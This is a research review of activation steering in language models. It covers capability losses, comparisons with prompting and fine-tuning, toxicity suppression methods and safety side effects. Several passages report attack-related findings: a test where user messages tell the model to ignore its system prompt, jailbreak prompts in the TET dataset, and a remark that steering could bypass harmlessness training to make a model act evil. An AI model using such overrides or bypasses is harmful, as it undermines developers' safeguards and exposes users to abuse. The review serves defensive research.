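SPARE had almost no effect on MMLU when it steered only the last token. When it steered every token, the models produced fragments of web addresses and scored close to chance, probably because this also distorts the model's processing of the question, which steering the last token leaves intact. Steering every token is also a much bigger intervention, and the strength was chosen for a single token. KPI lost less than 3 points in the same test, though it lost 9 on Gemma-2-9B with features chosen from a different dataset.

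Steering strength can change scores by just as much within one study. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, adding a fixed vector to every token of Llama-3.3-70B lowered MMLU accuracy by about 13 points when steering for honesty and 7 when steering for compassion, at the preferred strengths. At higher strengths of compassion steering, accuracy fell below 25%. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also cites earlier work in which weak steering preserved the model's abilities and stronger steering progressively reduced them.

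Researchers who use MMLU to choose the steering strength will almost inevitably report a small MMLU loss. *How Far Can You Steer?* tested such a rule on four models and seven behaviours, steered in both directions, for a total of 56 cases. In each case, the rule selected the strength with the largest effect that kept losses on three multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, within a set limit. With a limit of 1 percentage point, the selected strength was zero in 32 cases, partly because the rule allowed for statistical uncertainty. With a limit of 3 points, it was nonzero in 55 cases, and 44 of those settings stayed within the limit on new questions.

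At the settings chosen under the 3-point limit, GSM8K accuracy still fell by an average of 10.24 points, and the loss tended to grow with steering strength. The test used only 64 GSM8K questions, and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases, so the average is more reliable than any single result. The average drop is consistent with the SPARE results, where steering one token changed MMLU by less than a point but lowered GSM8K by 3 to 10 points. A developer who needs a steered model to reason in writing should therefore test that ability directly.

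Finally, methods differ in whether they act on ordinary questions. Honesty steering did, which caused the 16-point loss on Llama-3.3-70B. A method that doesn't act on such questions will keep the model's MMLU score, but that score doesn't measure how well the model reasons while steering is active. It is also weak evidence of safety. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steering models to refuse fewer harmless requests left their general abilities intact but made them substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

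## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A developer who wants a chatbot to talk about apple trees can tell it to. Steering takes more work and requires access to the model's activations, so it is worth using only if it does something prompting can't, or works better. In the first comparison across hundreds of concepts, in early 2025, prompting easily outperformed steering. A few newer steering methods have since scored higher than prompting on the same test, though their lead is small on the larger of the two models tested.

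### Five hundred concepts

Wu and colleagues ran that first comparison, AxBench, on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer they tested, they took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features. For the prompting baseline, they had a language model write an instruction for each concept and put it before the user's request. The score is the harmonic mean of ratings for concept presence, relevance and fluency, and ranges from 0 to 2. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. These are the results on the layer-20 concepts.

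| Method | Type | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuning, in AxBench's terms | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.714 | – |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | Steering | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| DiffMean | Steering | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature, chosen by label | Steering | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | Steering | 0.132 | 0.186 |

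Even the prompt's scores are far below 2. A response that lacks the concept scores 0, so a method would average roughly 0.731 if half its responses scored 1.5 and the other half scored 0.

On the smaller model, the best fine-tuning methods came within 0.02 of the prompt's score. On the larger one, the prompt led by about 0.3. The choice of layer strongly affected steering. ReFT-r1's scores ranged from 0.633 at layer 10 of the smaller model to 0.401 at layer 31 of the larger one. The prompt scored higher in both cases, with 0.698 and 1.072 on the concepts used for those layers.

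The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did badly, and worse than DiffMean, which only subtracts one average from another. The test should have suited them, because its concepts came from SAE labels, so every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. Inaccurate labels could explain part of the poor result, but using labelled examples to choose the feature gave slightly lower scores, so a better choice of feature would probably not have closed the gap.

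In AxBench, Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in existing text, and difference-of-means (DiffMean) directions were among the best. A DiffMean direction can therefore detect a concept reliably but be poor at making the model express it when added to the activations.

### Methods that overtook the prompt

Most of the methods that have closed the gap learn their interventions by gradient descent. The table compares them with the prompt. A-PSR steers every layer and the LoReFT intervention steers four, while the other steering methods act only at layer 20. "New concepts" are concepts that were not in the method's training data. Only HyperSteer and FLAS can steer towards these, because both work from a written description of the concept.

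| Method | 2B | 9B | 2B, new concepts | 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| RePS, single vector | 0.606 | 0.892 | – | – |
| RePS, LoReFT intervention | 0.805 | 0.757 | – | – |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 | – | – |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 | 1.015 | 1.113 |

RePS beat the prompt only on the smaller model. Wu, Yu and colleagues (*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, 2025) also tested RePS on two newer models with 100 concepts, and the prompt scored higher on both. On Gemma-3-12B, the prompt scored 1.486 and the best RePS intervention, a single vector, scored 1.230. On Gemma-3-27B, the scores were 1.547 and 1.269.

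On both models, HyperSteer beat the prompt by less than 0.02 on familiar concepts, but it fell well behind on new ones. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) note in *HyperSteer* that the small models they steered follow instructions less well than leading open models do. Prompting is easier to beat on models that follow instructions poorly.

A-PSR had a clearer lead. Heyman and Vandeputte report that it did so by expressing the concept more strongly, but that its answers on the smaller model became noticeably less relevant.

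FLAS has the highest scores using one fixed strength, whereas AxBench chose a separate strength for each concept. But on the larger model, FLAS leads prompting by only 0.022 on new concepts, and the two scores come from different concepts. Jin and colleagues chose their own 100 new concepts because AxBench's list was not public, and they took the prompting score from earlier work. On the smaller model, the 95% confidence interval for FLAS runs from 0.968 to 1.060. If the uncertainty on the larger model is similar, a difference of 0.022 could easily be due to chance.

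A-PSR and FLAS both beat prompting by less on the larger model. A-PSR's lead falls from 0.140 to 0.045, and FLAS's lead on new concepts falls from 0.253 to 0.022. Together with the RePS results on Gemma 3, this suggests that prompting gets harder to beat as models get better at following instructions.

AxBench may also favour learned methods, because GPT-4o-mini both wrote the example responses and judges the results. A method that learns to imitate those examples may pick up the judge's way of expressing a concept. AxBench measures few side effects, and when Yang and colleagues measured eleven, no steering method beat their prompt on both concept expression and side effects.

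Heyman and Vandeputte also tested how strongly three instruction-tuned models showed evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. At the same level of coherence as prompting, A-PSR scored 83.9 out of 100 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 71.6 for prompting, and it was about one point ahead on two Llama models. In another test, which used formatting instructions from IFEval, prompting mostly did better. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of the instructions when prompted and 71.9% with the best PSR variant.

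Some of those formatting instructions include a detail that a prompt can specify but a vector for "write in sections" can't, such as the number of sections. When the researchers left out instructions with such details, the version of A-PSR trained on response probabilities beat the prompt on three of four models.

Steering has also outperformed some kinds of fine-tuning. A single steering vector trained with RePS scored about 0.28 higher than LoRA on both Gemma 3 models, although Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that LoRA might have done better if its settings had been tuned more thoroughly. Fine-tuning can reduce fluency too, for example when a model learns to imitate a particular author.

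### Sixty concepts in base and instruction-tuned models

Macocco and colleagues compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on simpler concepts. The 60 concepts were ten categories, such as vegetables and sports, and five members of each category. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of four models (SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters). For every combination of model, method and concept, they generated 1,000 continuations of short prompts such as "Describe a place".

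Macocco and colleagues prompted for a concept by adding a sentence such as "You are an expert of carrots". They fine-tuned by training LoRA adapters on 400 sentences about the concept. The steering methods (ITI, CAA and Linear AcT) used the same 400 sentences and compared them with sentences about the other concepts.

In the base models, prompting and fine-tuning produced text that was more fluent and more clearly about the concept than steering did. Steering methods that expressed the concept tended to make the model repeat itself or ignore the prompt. Of the steering methods, CAA best balanced expressing the concept with avoiding these problems. Fine-tuned models often copied the ornate style of their training sentences. For example, the fine-tuned version of the smallest Qwen model began a myth with "A long, dark night saw a lone carrot thrive".

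Steering had little effect on the instruction-tuned models. Their concept scores were only just above those of the unsteered models, and most of their text was indistinguishable from unsteered text. They stayed fluent and kept answering the prompt, but they did not write about the target concept. As the Qwen models got larger, steering became less effective and prompting became more effective. However, all three steering methods removed toxicity better than prompting or fine-tuning did.

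### Can instruction-tuned models be steered?

Macocco and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models are much harder to steer. Yet A-PSR and FLAS get some of their best results on such models, and Panickssery and colleagues changed the behaviour of Llama 2 Chat with simple averages. Instruction tuning alone therefore can't explain the failure. The model family probably doesn't explain it either, since FLAS scored 0.960 on new concepts with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a close relative of the models that Macocco and colleagues tested.

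How researchers obtain the direction matters more. Heyman and Vandeputte's persona test includes several methods that add a constant vector, so it can separate the effects of two of the choices involved. The scores below are out of 100 and compare the methods where their responses are as coherent as the prompted ones.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
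| Learned vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Learned vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Training the vector to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations added 14 to 29 points, and doing this at every layer added another 35 to 41 points. Macocco and colleagues also steered many layers, so their problem was not that they steered too few. But none of their methods trained a direction on what the steered model would write or on the effect of a prompt.

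Even a simple average of the right activations can steer an instruction-tuned model. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) steered three such models towards everyday subjects such as cats and coffee, several personas and styles, refusal, and nonsense. They varied which activations they used to compute the steering vector, but searched the same layers and strengths each time. They counted a response as a success only if it showed the target and remained readable.

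| Text the activations came from | Success rate, last token | Success rate, average of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt asking for the behaviour | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| The prompt and a response | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| A response alone | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model is about to do. At the end of a prompt that asks for emoji, the model is about to write them, so the activation may contain whatever prepares it to do that, whereas at the end of a finished response the activation may only record that emoji have appeared. This could also explain why DiffMean detects concepts well in AxBench but steers poorly, since its activations come from texts that already contain the concept.

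Macocco and colleagues took their vectors from activations that resemble those in the weakest rows of this table. For ITI and CAA, they used the last token of a finished sentence, and for Linear AcT, they used an average over tokens. For the instruction-tuned models, they presented each sentence as the answer to "Tell me something", a prompt that did not indicate the concept. However, they used the same sentences for the base models, where steering worked, so a poor source of activations can explain the difference between base and instruction-tuned models only if the source matters more after instruction tuning. Ye and colleagues' results don't show whether it does, because they tested no base models.

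Steering strength is another possible cause. Ye and colleagues report the best result from a search over layers and strengths, so a developer using a default setting might get a worse one. Macocco and colleagues report no such search for their steering methods, though they recommend one for ITI and Linear AcT. Steering that is too weak would also produce fluent text that looks unsteered.

Stronger steering might not have helped Linear AcT, though. Jin and colleagues tested it on the instruction-tuned Gemma models, where it scored between 0.144 and 0.270 on AxBench, and its text broke down at high strengths on Gemma-2-9B. This supports Macocco and colleagues' result for Linear AcT.

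The comparison is still good evidence that the same settings can work on a base model and fail on its instruction-tuned version, but it doesn't show that instruction-tuned models resist steering in general. Separating the causes would require testing a range of strengths on both versions of the same model, with vectors from both kinds of activation.

### The case for steering

Steering has an adjustable strength, which a prompt lacks and which advocates often mention first, but the adjustment works only over a limited range. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that stronger steering increased a trait at first and then reduced it. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) reports that many methods are sensitive to their settings.

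FLAS handles this better than most methods. On Gemma-2-2B, its concept score kept rising up to the highest setting tested, which was twice the maximum used in training. But fluency had fallen to about 0.85 out of 2 at that setting, so even FLAS needs a limit. A developer who wants only two or three levels of formality can probably describe them in a prompt instead.

Steering also leaves no instruction in the prompt for a user to override. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules about what the model should not write. The users' messages told the model to ignore its system prompt, the developer's instructions that normally come before the conversation. The suppression scores below run from 0 to 2, and higher is better.

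| Defence | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Instruction after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| RePS vector | 0.870 | 0.734 |

Instructions protected the larger model less well, probably because a model that follows instructions better also follows the attacker's. This is the strongest practical argument for steering, but it applies only when users have a reason to override the developer's settings. In a suppression test without an attack, the prompt scored 1.297 and 1.258 on these models, while the vector scored 1.035 and 1.031.

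The attacks also targeted the system prompt, which gave steering an advantage. When a different attack filled the prompt with examples of the forbidden behaviour, the vector did about as well as an instruction placed after the user's message. The experiment did not test an attacker who knew about the vector, who might look for requests on which it works poorly.

A steering vector uses no tokens, while an instruction takes up part of the context window and adds processing to each request. The saving is small for a one-sentence instruction, and a server can cache the computation for an instruction that doesn't change. The saving matters more when a prompt needs many examples. But some steering methods that compete with prompting add computation of their own. HyperSteer runs a shortened copy of the model to produce each vector, and FLAS passes activations through an extra network three times.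 A-PSR adds much less, only a small calculation at each layer.

Finally, Yang and colleagues argue that steering remains useful because a developer can increase its strength to get strong effects. The persona test on Qwen2.5-7B supports this, since A-PSR expressed the persona much more strongly than the prompt did without making the text less coherent. Harmlessness training may keep a model from following an instruction to act evil, and steering could get around that training. For harmless concepts, a more forceful prompt may be enough, since Yang and colleagues' fixed instruction expressed concepts as strongly as A-PSR on Gemma-2-9B, though its answers were less relevant. Braun and colleagues found that combining an instruction with moderate steering gave the best balance in summaries.

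## Toxic language

Macocco and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning were better than steering at adding a concept to a model's output, but worse at keeping toxic language out of it. Several other teams have tried to steer models away from toxicity, often with the same prompts and classifier, so comparing their results shows how the methods improved and how they affected text quality.

### Prompts and classifiers

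A toxicity test needs prompts that tend to draw out insults, slurs or threats, and a classifier to score what the model writes next. The best-known prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that Samuel Gehman and colleagues released in 2020. They took about 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit and split each one in two. The model continues the first part. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives the example "So, I'm starting to think she's full of ...". The sentences range from harmless to very toxic, and some researchers use only the harder ones. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) uses about 1,200 of these.

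People, however, rarely give a chatbot half a sentence to complete. For *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Luong, Le and colleagues (2024) therefore built a set of prompts, Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), from more than a million real conversations with language models. They used a classifier to find 6,571 prompts whose original responses looked hateful, then gave these prompts to five open models. For each of six kinds of toxicity, such as insults and threats, they kept the 1,000 prompts that drew the most toxic responses. The six lists overlap, so TET contains 2,546 prompts, including jailbreaks written to get around a model's safety training. Average toxicity scores on TET ranged from 17.9 out of 100 for Llama-2-70B-Chat to 58.5 for OpenChat 3.5. These scores reflect hard cases rather than everyday use, because the researchers chose prompts that had already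 produced toxic text.

Gehman and colleagues scored text with Perspective API, an online service from Google. Its scores can change between versions, which makes old results hard to reproduce (*TriEval*, 2026). *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with a publicly downloadable classifier based on the language model RoBERTa, which many later steering studies also use. The two classifiers agreed well but not perfectly (a kappa of 0.66). The choice of scorer still matters a lot. When Rodríguez and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B without steering, the RoBERTa classifier classified 4.2% of its continuations as toxic, while an LLM judge classified 13.4% as toxic.

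Steering a model away from toxicity is a looser goal than steering it towards a topic such as carrots, because the model can still write almost anything else. Most of its continuations would have been harmless without steering. Refusals, evasive answers and strings of random words also count as successes unless the researchers check for them.

### Damping expert neurons

Suau and colleagues looked for individual neurons that respond to toxic text. They ran each model on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic online comments and recorded every neuron's highest value in each comment. They then calculated each neuron's AUROC, the chance that a random toxic comment produces a higher value than a random non-toxic one. A neuron unrelated to toxicity has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has 1. They called every neuron above 0.5 an expert.

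Setting all the experts to zero destroyed the model. Many neurons are only slightly above 0.5, so this removes a large part of the network that is mostly doing other work. The researchers' method, AurA, instead multiplies each expert's value by

1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5).

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.52 keeps 96% of its value, one with 0.75 keeps half, and one that detects toxic text perfectly is set to zero. The method has no strength setting to choose, and a developer can build the scaling factors into the model's weights. The table shows results for MPT-7B, whose perplexity on Wikipedia text was 5.98 without intervention.

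| Intervention | Toxicity divided by | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Set all experts to zero | – | Over 1,000 |
| Set only the top experts to zero, best number | 1.1 | 6.04 |
| Halve only the top experts, best number | 2.3 | 6.90 |
| AurA | 1.8 | 6.32 |

Halving the activations of the top expert neurons removed more toxicity than AurA did, but the researchers had to search for how many neurons to damp and by how much. Damping random neurons raised perplexity and hardly changed toxicity, so the choice of neurons mattered.

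AurA was less effective when the prompt encouraged toxic text. In Falcon-7B, it divided the toxicity score by 3.3 on non-toxic prompts but by only 1.4 on toxic ones. It also failed on some instructions that asked a model to be unethical and foolish, probably because the example comments did not cover those traits.

### Results with Linear AcT

Rodríguez and colleagues then compared AurA with methods that shift activations, using two models and 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. ActAdd is Turner and colleagues' activation addition. Mean-AcT is a simpler version of Linear AcT that corrects each unit's average activation but not its spread. Toxicity and MMLU are percentages, and perplexity is the steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia text.

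| Method | Toxic (classifier), Gemma-2-2B | Toxic (judge) | Perplexity | MMLU | Toxic (classifier), Llama-3-8B | Toxic (judge) | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.17 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 53.1 | 5.80 | 15.0 | 9.1 | 65.3 |
| ActAdd | 3.96 | 13.4 | 14.7 | 53.0 | 5.57 | 15.7 | 9.7 | 65.5 |
| AurA | 2.12 | 9.0 | 14.2 | 53.0 | 1.90 | 8.1 | 9.5 | 65.5 |
| ITI | 0.74 | 5.4 | 14.9 | 52.6 | 1.60 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 64.7 |
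| Mean-AcT | 0.54 | 4.1 | 14.2 | 51.6 | 1.38 | 5.6 | 9.6 | 64.7 |
| Linear AcT | 0.56 | 4.1 | 14.8 | 51.3 | 1.35 | 6.7 | 9.6 | 64.5 |

On Gemma-2-2B, Linear AcT reduced toxicity by a factor of 7.5 according to the classifier, but only about 3.2 according to the judge. Mean-AcT did about as well, so correcting the spread of the activations brought no clear benefit here. Perplexity rose only slightly, partly because the test used the strength that removed the most toxicity while raising perplexity by less than 1. ITI worked best at a strength of 8 on one model and 3 on the other, while the AcT methods worked best at 1, their natural end point, on both.

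Newer methods have reduced toxicity further on the same kind of test. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) reports up to 43% less toxicity than Linear AcT. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) found that one strong competing method often raised perplexity sharply, especially in small models.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

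For their removal experiment, Macocco and colleagues took training text from RealToxicityPrompts and tested the models on TET. They trained the steering methods on 356 very toxic texts and 379 harmless ones. They trained the LoRA adapters on 455 texts that began with a toxic prompt and continued harmlessly, because a model fine-tuned on unrelated harmless text would not learn how to respond to a toxic prompt. For prompting, they used ten instructions from Suau and colleagues, such as one to complete the text like a caring friend or therapist.

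ITI, CAA and Linear AcT all reduced toxicity more than prompting or LoRA did, often by a wide margin. Steering was less effective on the instruction-tuned models than on the base models, but it usually had at least a mild effect on them, unlike in the injection experiment.

Macocco and colleagues warn that they tried only simple prompts and that automatically optimised ones might do better. Their prompts were also a poor fit for the test, because they were instructions to complete a text, while TET consists largely of requests to a chatbot, including some jailbreaks with conflicting instructions. Fine-tuning may also have been at a disadvantage, since the researchers chose its settings using the injection task.

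Other comparisons are less favourable to steering. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) compared a prompt with eight other methods, allowing only settings that kept perplexity below a limit. On RealToxicityPrompts, the prompt lowered the toxicity score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 0.110, CAA at several layers lowered it by 0.114, and the best method by 0.128. With only 100 test prompts, those differences mean little. On Gemma-2-2B, the prompt lowered the score by 0.053 and ITI by 0.119. Prompting may therefore be a reasonable first choice for an instruction-tuned model that faces ordinary toxic prompts, while steering may be more useful for base models and jailbreaks.

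AurA can also be combined with prompting. On Falcon-7B-instruct, Suau and colleagues found that detoxifying prompts alone reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.28 on average, and that adding AurA increased the reduction to a factor of 2.35. When they instead prompted the model to be toxic, AurA still halved toxicity on average.

### Weighting examples by influence

All these methods treat every toxic example as equally informative. But a threat and a sexist joke have few words in common, and some comments labelled toxic are barely toxic. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, October 2026) gives more weight to the examples that contribute most to the model's representation of toxicity.

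They first wrote prompts with two possible endings, one toxic and one harmless, and calculated the direction q in which the model's weights would have to change to favour the toxic endings. For each example z, they then calculated the gradient g(z) of the model's loss on it. The influence of the example is

influence(z) = −q · (G + cI)⁻¹ g(z),

where G measures how much a change in the weights alters the model's predictions on ordinary text, c is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. Dividing by G, in effect, discounts changes that would disrupt everything the model writes. An example scores high if learning from it would make toxic endings more likely without much other disruption.

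The researchers standardised the scores within each layer and turned them into weights that add up to 1. For example, if three toxic comments have standardised scores of 1, 0 and −1, the simplest setting makes their weights proportional to e¹, e⁰ and e⁻¹, which gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a unit takes the values 8, 4 and 0 on these comments, its ordinary average is 4, but its weighted average is 6.3. The steering map then uses 6.3 as the typical toxic value.

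Dixon and colleagues applied the weights to Linear AcT and LinEAS, giving IF-Act and IF-LinEAS. LinEAS is a related method that trains the maps for all layers together. The table compares results for suppressing toxicity on TET prompts with results for inducing mentions of seven everyday objects, such as books and balloons. An LLM judge decided whether each output was toxic or mentioned the object. All figures are percentages except perplexity on Wikipedia text.

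| Model and method | Toxic | Perplexity, suppression | MMLU, suppression | Object present | Perplexity, induction | MMLU, induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, none | 21.9 | 32.3 | 55.0 | 1.8 | 32.3 | 54.9 |
| Linear AcT | 9.8 | 32.4 | 52.4 | 70.8 | 91.2 | 46.6 |
| IF-Act | 5.9 | 51.6 | 43.8 | 72.1 | 1,010 | 26.7 |
| LinEAS | 8.3 | 32.4 | 52.0 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 49.9 |
| IF-LinEAS | 7.3 | 34.6 | 52.0 | 58.4 | 61.6 | 48.9 |
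| Llama-3.2-3B, none | 22.4 | 24.2 | 56.2 | 3.5 | 24.2 | 55.7 |
| Linear AcT | 19.3 | 26.1 | 51.7 | 25.1 | 38.6 | 43.1 |
| IF-Act | 19.5 | 34.7 | 27.6 | 2.9 | 185,000 | 28.9 |
| LinEAS | 11.5 | 25.5 | 55.4 | 28.7 | 44.9 | 49.7 |
| IF-LinEAS | 9.7 | 25.1 | 55.4 | 42.0 | 149.8 | 41.0 |

When the goal was suppression, weighting improved LinEAS without lowering MMLU scores further. The gains on TET are small and could be due to chance, but on a test with Jigsaw (a standard set of labelled online comments), toxicity fell from 9.5% to 1.8% on Gemma and from 10.1% to 5.2% on Llama. IF-Act has a much worse trade-off between toxicity and MMLU performance. On Llama, it lowered MMLU scores almost to the level of guessing and left TET toxicity about the same as ordinary Linear AcT did.

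### Why suppression costs less

For every steering method in that table, perplexity rose less under suppression than under induction. The concepts differ, so toxicity itself could partly explain the gap. But Dixon and colleagues also steered the same models towards toxicity, and perplexity rose steadily with steering strength, while it stayed roughly constant when they steered away from toxicity.

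They attribute this to the smaller change that suppression requires. Suppose a model gives a swear word a probability of 0.2 and eight ordinary words 0.1 each. Removing the swear word raises the others to 0.125 each, so the model still chooses among the eight words in the same proportions. Raising the swear word to 0.9 leaves the others only 0.0125 each, and the model will repeat itself. Suppression also moves activations towards those of harmless text, which the later layers routinely handle.

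IF-LinEAS depends less on the first and last layers for suppressing toxicity than for inducing objects. When Dixon and colleagues left out those layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the share of toxic TET outputs rose only from 9.7% to 11.8%, but success at inducing objects fell from 42.0% to 8.6%.

However, suppression can be too strong, as it was in the steered summaries that filled up with the word "and". Wikipedia perplexity and MMLU measure the damage on harmless text, but developers also need to know what the model writes after a toxic prompt.

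### Broken or evasive text

A toxicity classifier can't distinguish a considerate answer from gibberish, and neither can a judge that scores only toxicity. A perplexity limit does not solve the problem. In Saadatinia and colleagues' comparison, one method that did well on Llama had a normalised perplexity of 0.34, far below the limit of 1.5, but text that predictable may well be repetitive.

Reversing the vector helps check whether steering reduces toxicity specifically or just disrupts the model. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes steering a model that generates proteins, where toxic means biologically harmful. Adding the toxicity vector at every layer and removing it both sharply reduced toxicity, so the intervention was probably just disrupting the model. Dixon and colleagues' methods mostly pass this check, because steering in the opposite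 direction made the text more toxic. In Suau and colleagues' similar check with random neurons, moderate damage alone did not lower toxicity.

It also helps to score toxicity, fluency and relevance on the same responses and count how many pass all three. Suppose steering reduces toxic responses from 20 in 100 to 5, but 10 of the 15 responses that are no longer toxic are just repeated words. Average fluency falls only from 2 to 1.8, which looks like a small drop, but steering produced a usable answer in only 5 of the 15 cases. Researchers testing a chatbot should count refusals separately, because a refusal may be the right response to a request for abuse but not to a question about it.

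Suau and colleagues' human annotators confirmed part of the result, judging AurA's continuations to be about half as toxic as the original model's. It is less clear whether steered responses still answer the prompt. Macocco and colleagues also tried to score this, but the judge model's safety training often kept it from returning a score for toxic prompts. Their fluency scores come from the injection task.

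## Refusal, honesty, bias and other safety behaviours

A vector that makes a model less toxic may also change how often it refuses requests, flatters users or invents facts. These are cases of entanglement, in which steering one concept also changes another. Entanglement differs from a general loss of capability, such as the drop in Llama-3.3-70B's MMLU accuracy under honesty steering. A steered model might start agreeing with whatever the user says but still answer chemistry questions as well as before, and MMLU would not detect the change.

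A model too damaged to write coherent instructions can also seem safer, just as gibberish can pass for non-toxic text. So researchers need to report safety and capability separately, not only in a composite score such as SteerScope's.

In an early study of steering for safety, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic tried in 2024 to reduce social bias by steering SAE features. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* cites their work as evidence that steering with SAE features gives mixed results and can degrade a model's capabilities. Later studies have looked more closely at how steering affects other safety behaviours.

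### Nine safety perspectives

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at ICML, is the broadest of these studies. It groups 18 datasets into nine perspectives.

| Perspective | Desired behaviour |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining clearly harmful requests |
| Explicit bias | Disagreeing with toxic statements about groups of people |
| Implicit bias | Answering questions about people without relying on stereotypes |
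| Intrinsic hallucination | Staying consistent with a supplied text |
| Extrinsic hallucination | Not inventing facts when there is no supplied text |
| Social behaviours | Not flattering users, claiming human traits, favouring a brand or prolonging conversations |
| Reasoning | Answering simple and expert-level questions correctly |
| Epistemic integrity | Rejecting misconceptions, and rephrasing a user's opinion without altering it |
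| Normative judgement | Judging everyday moral dilemmas correctly; the benchmark also tracks political leaning |

The researchers steered the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to reduce each kind of bias and hallucination, then tested the models on all the other perspectives. Suppressing refusal worked better than the other interventions they tested and had the largest side effects, including a drop of up to 26 percentage points in accuracy on moral dilemmas.

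Three of the five methods were CAA, PCA and LAT, which add a vector to the activations. The other two, DIM and ACE, start from a difference of averages v, scaled to length 1, but use it to replace part of the activation:

DIM: h′ = h − (h · v)v

ACE: h′ = h − (h · v)v + (m · v)v

Here m is the average activation on examples without the behaviour. Suppose an activation has a component of 7 along v, and the average component on those examples is 2. DIM sets the component to 0, while ACE sets it to 2, the average without the behaviour.

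For each target, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If a model's score rises from 0.80 to 0.85, the method has closed (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 25% of the gap to a perfect score. They measured side effects with

entanglement = √(average of the squared changes on all the other datasets).

Squaring gives large changes more weight. Four changes of 5 points produce an entanglement of 5, while one change of 20 points and three of zero produce an entanglement of 10.

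### Which combinations worked

DIM and ACE had the strongest effects on bias. No method was consistently good at reducing hallucination, and the best method depended on the model. The table gives effectiveness divided by entanglement for three sizes of Qwen-2.5, so a higher number means more improvement for the same side effects. A negative number means steering made the target behaviour worse.

| Method | Bias, 1.5B | Bias, 3B | Bias, 7B | Hallucination, 1.5B | Hallucination, 3B | Hallucination, 7B |
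|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | −2.75 | 0.54 | 6.88 | 1.20 | −1.89 | 0.49 |
| ACE | −0.23 | 0.17 | 2.15 | 1.25 | 3.17 | 1.20 |
| CAA | −0.23 | 1.46 | −0.05 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| PCA | 2.46 | 0.82 | 5.31 | 2.15 | 2.29 | 0.58 |
| LAT | 3.53 | 3.34 | 8.37 | 1.80 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

LAT had the best ratio for bias at every model size. But a method can get a high ratio by doing very little, and Siu and colleagues note that LAT's improvements in bias were small in absolute terms. DIM made bias worse in the smallest model but had the second-best ratio in the largest. All three models belong to the same family, so a developer can't safely choose a method from results on another model, even a related one.

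Steering towards better moral judgement barely helped Qwen-2.5-7B, helped Gemma-2-2B moderately, and improved Llama-3.1-8B by up to 21.2 points. Doing this with ACE or CAA also made Llama contradict supplied texts less often, but it increased both kinds of bias and the number of invented facts.

### Where the side effects appeared

The next table gives the average entanglement, in percentage points, when the researchers steered bias or hallucination. It leaves out political leaning because neither direction counts as better.

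| Perspective affected | Steering against bias | Steering against hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Refusal | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Hallucination | 2.2 | – |
| Bias | – | 2.9 |
| Epistemic integrity | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Social behaviours | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Moral judgement | 3.4 | 6.9 |

Reasoning changed by about one point, while social behaviours and moral judgement changed by three to seven. A developer who checked only reasoning would miss most of the change. The reasoning questions and moral dilemmas were both multiple-choice, so the format doesn't explain why moral judgement changed more. However, the reasoning questions needed only a one-letter answer, which can understate damage.

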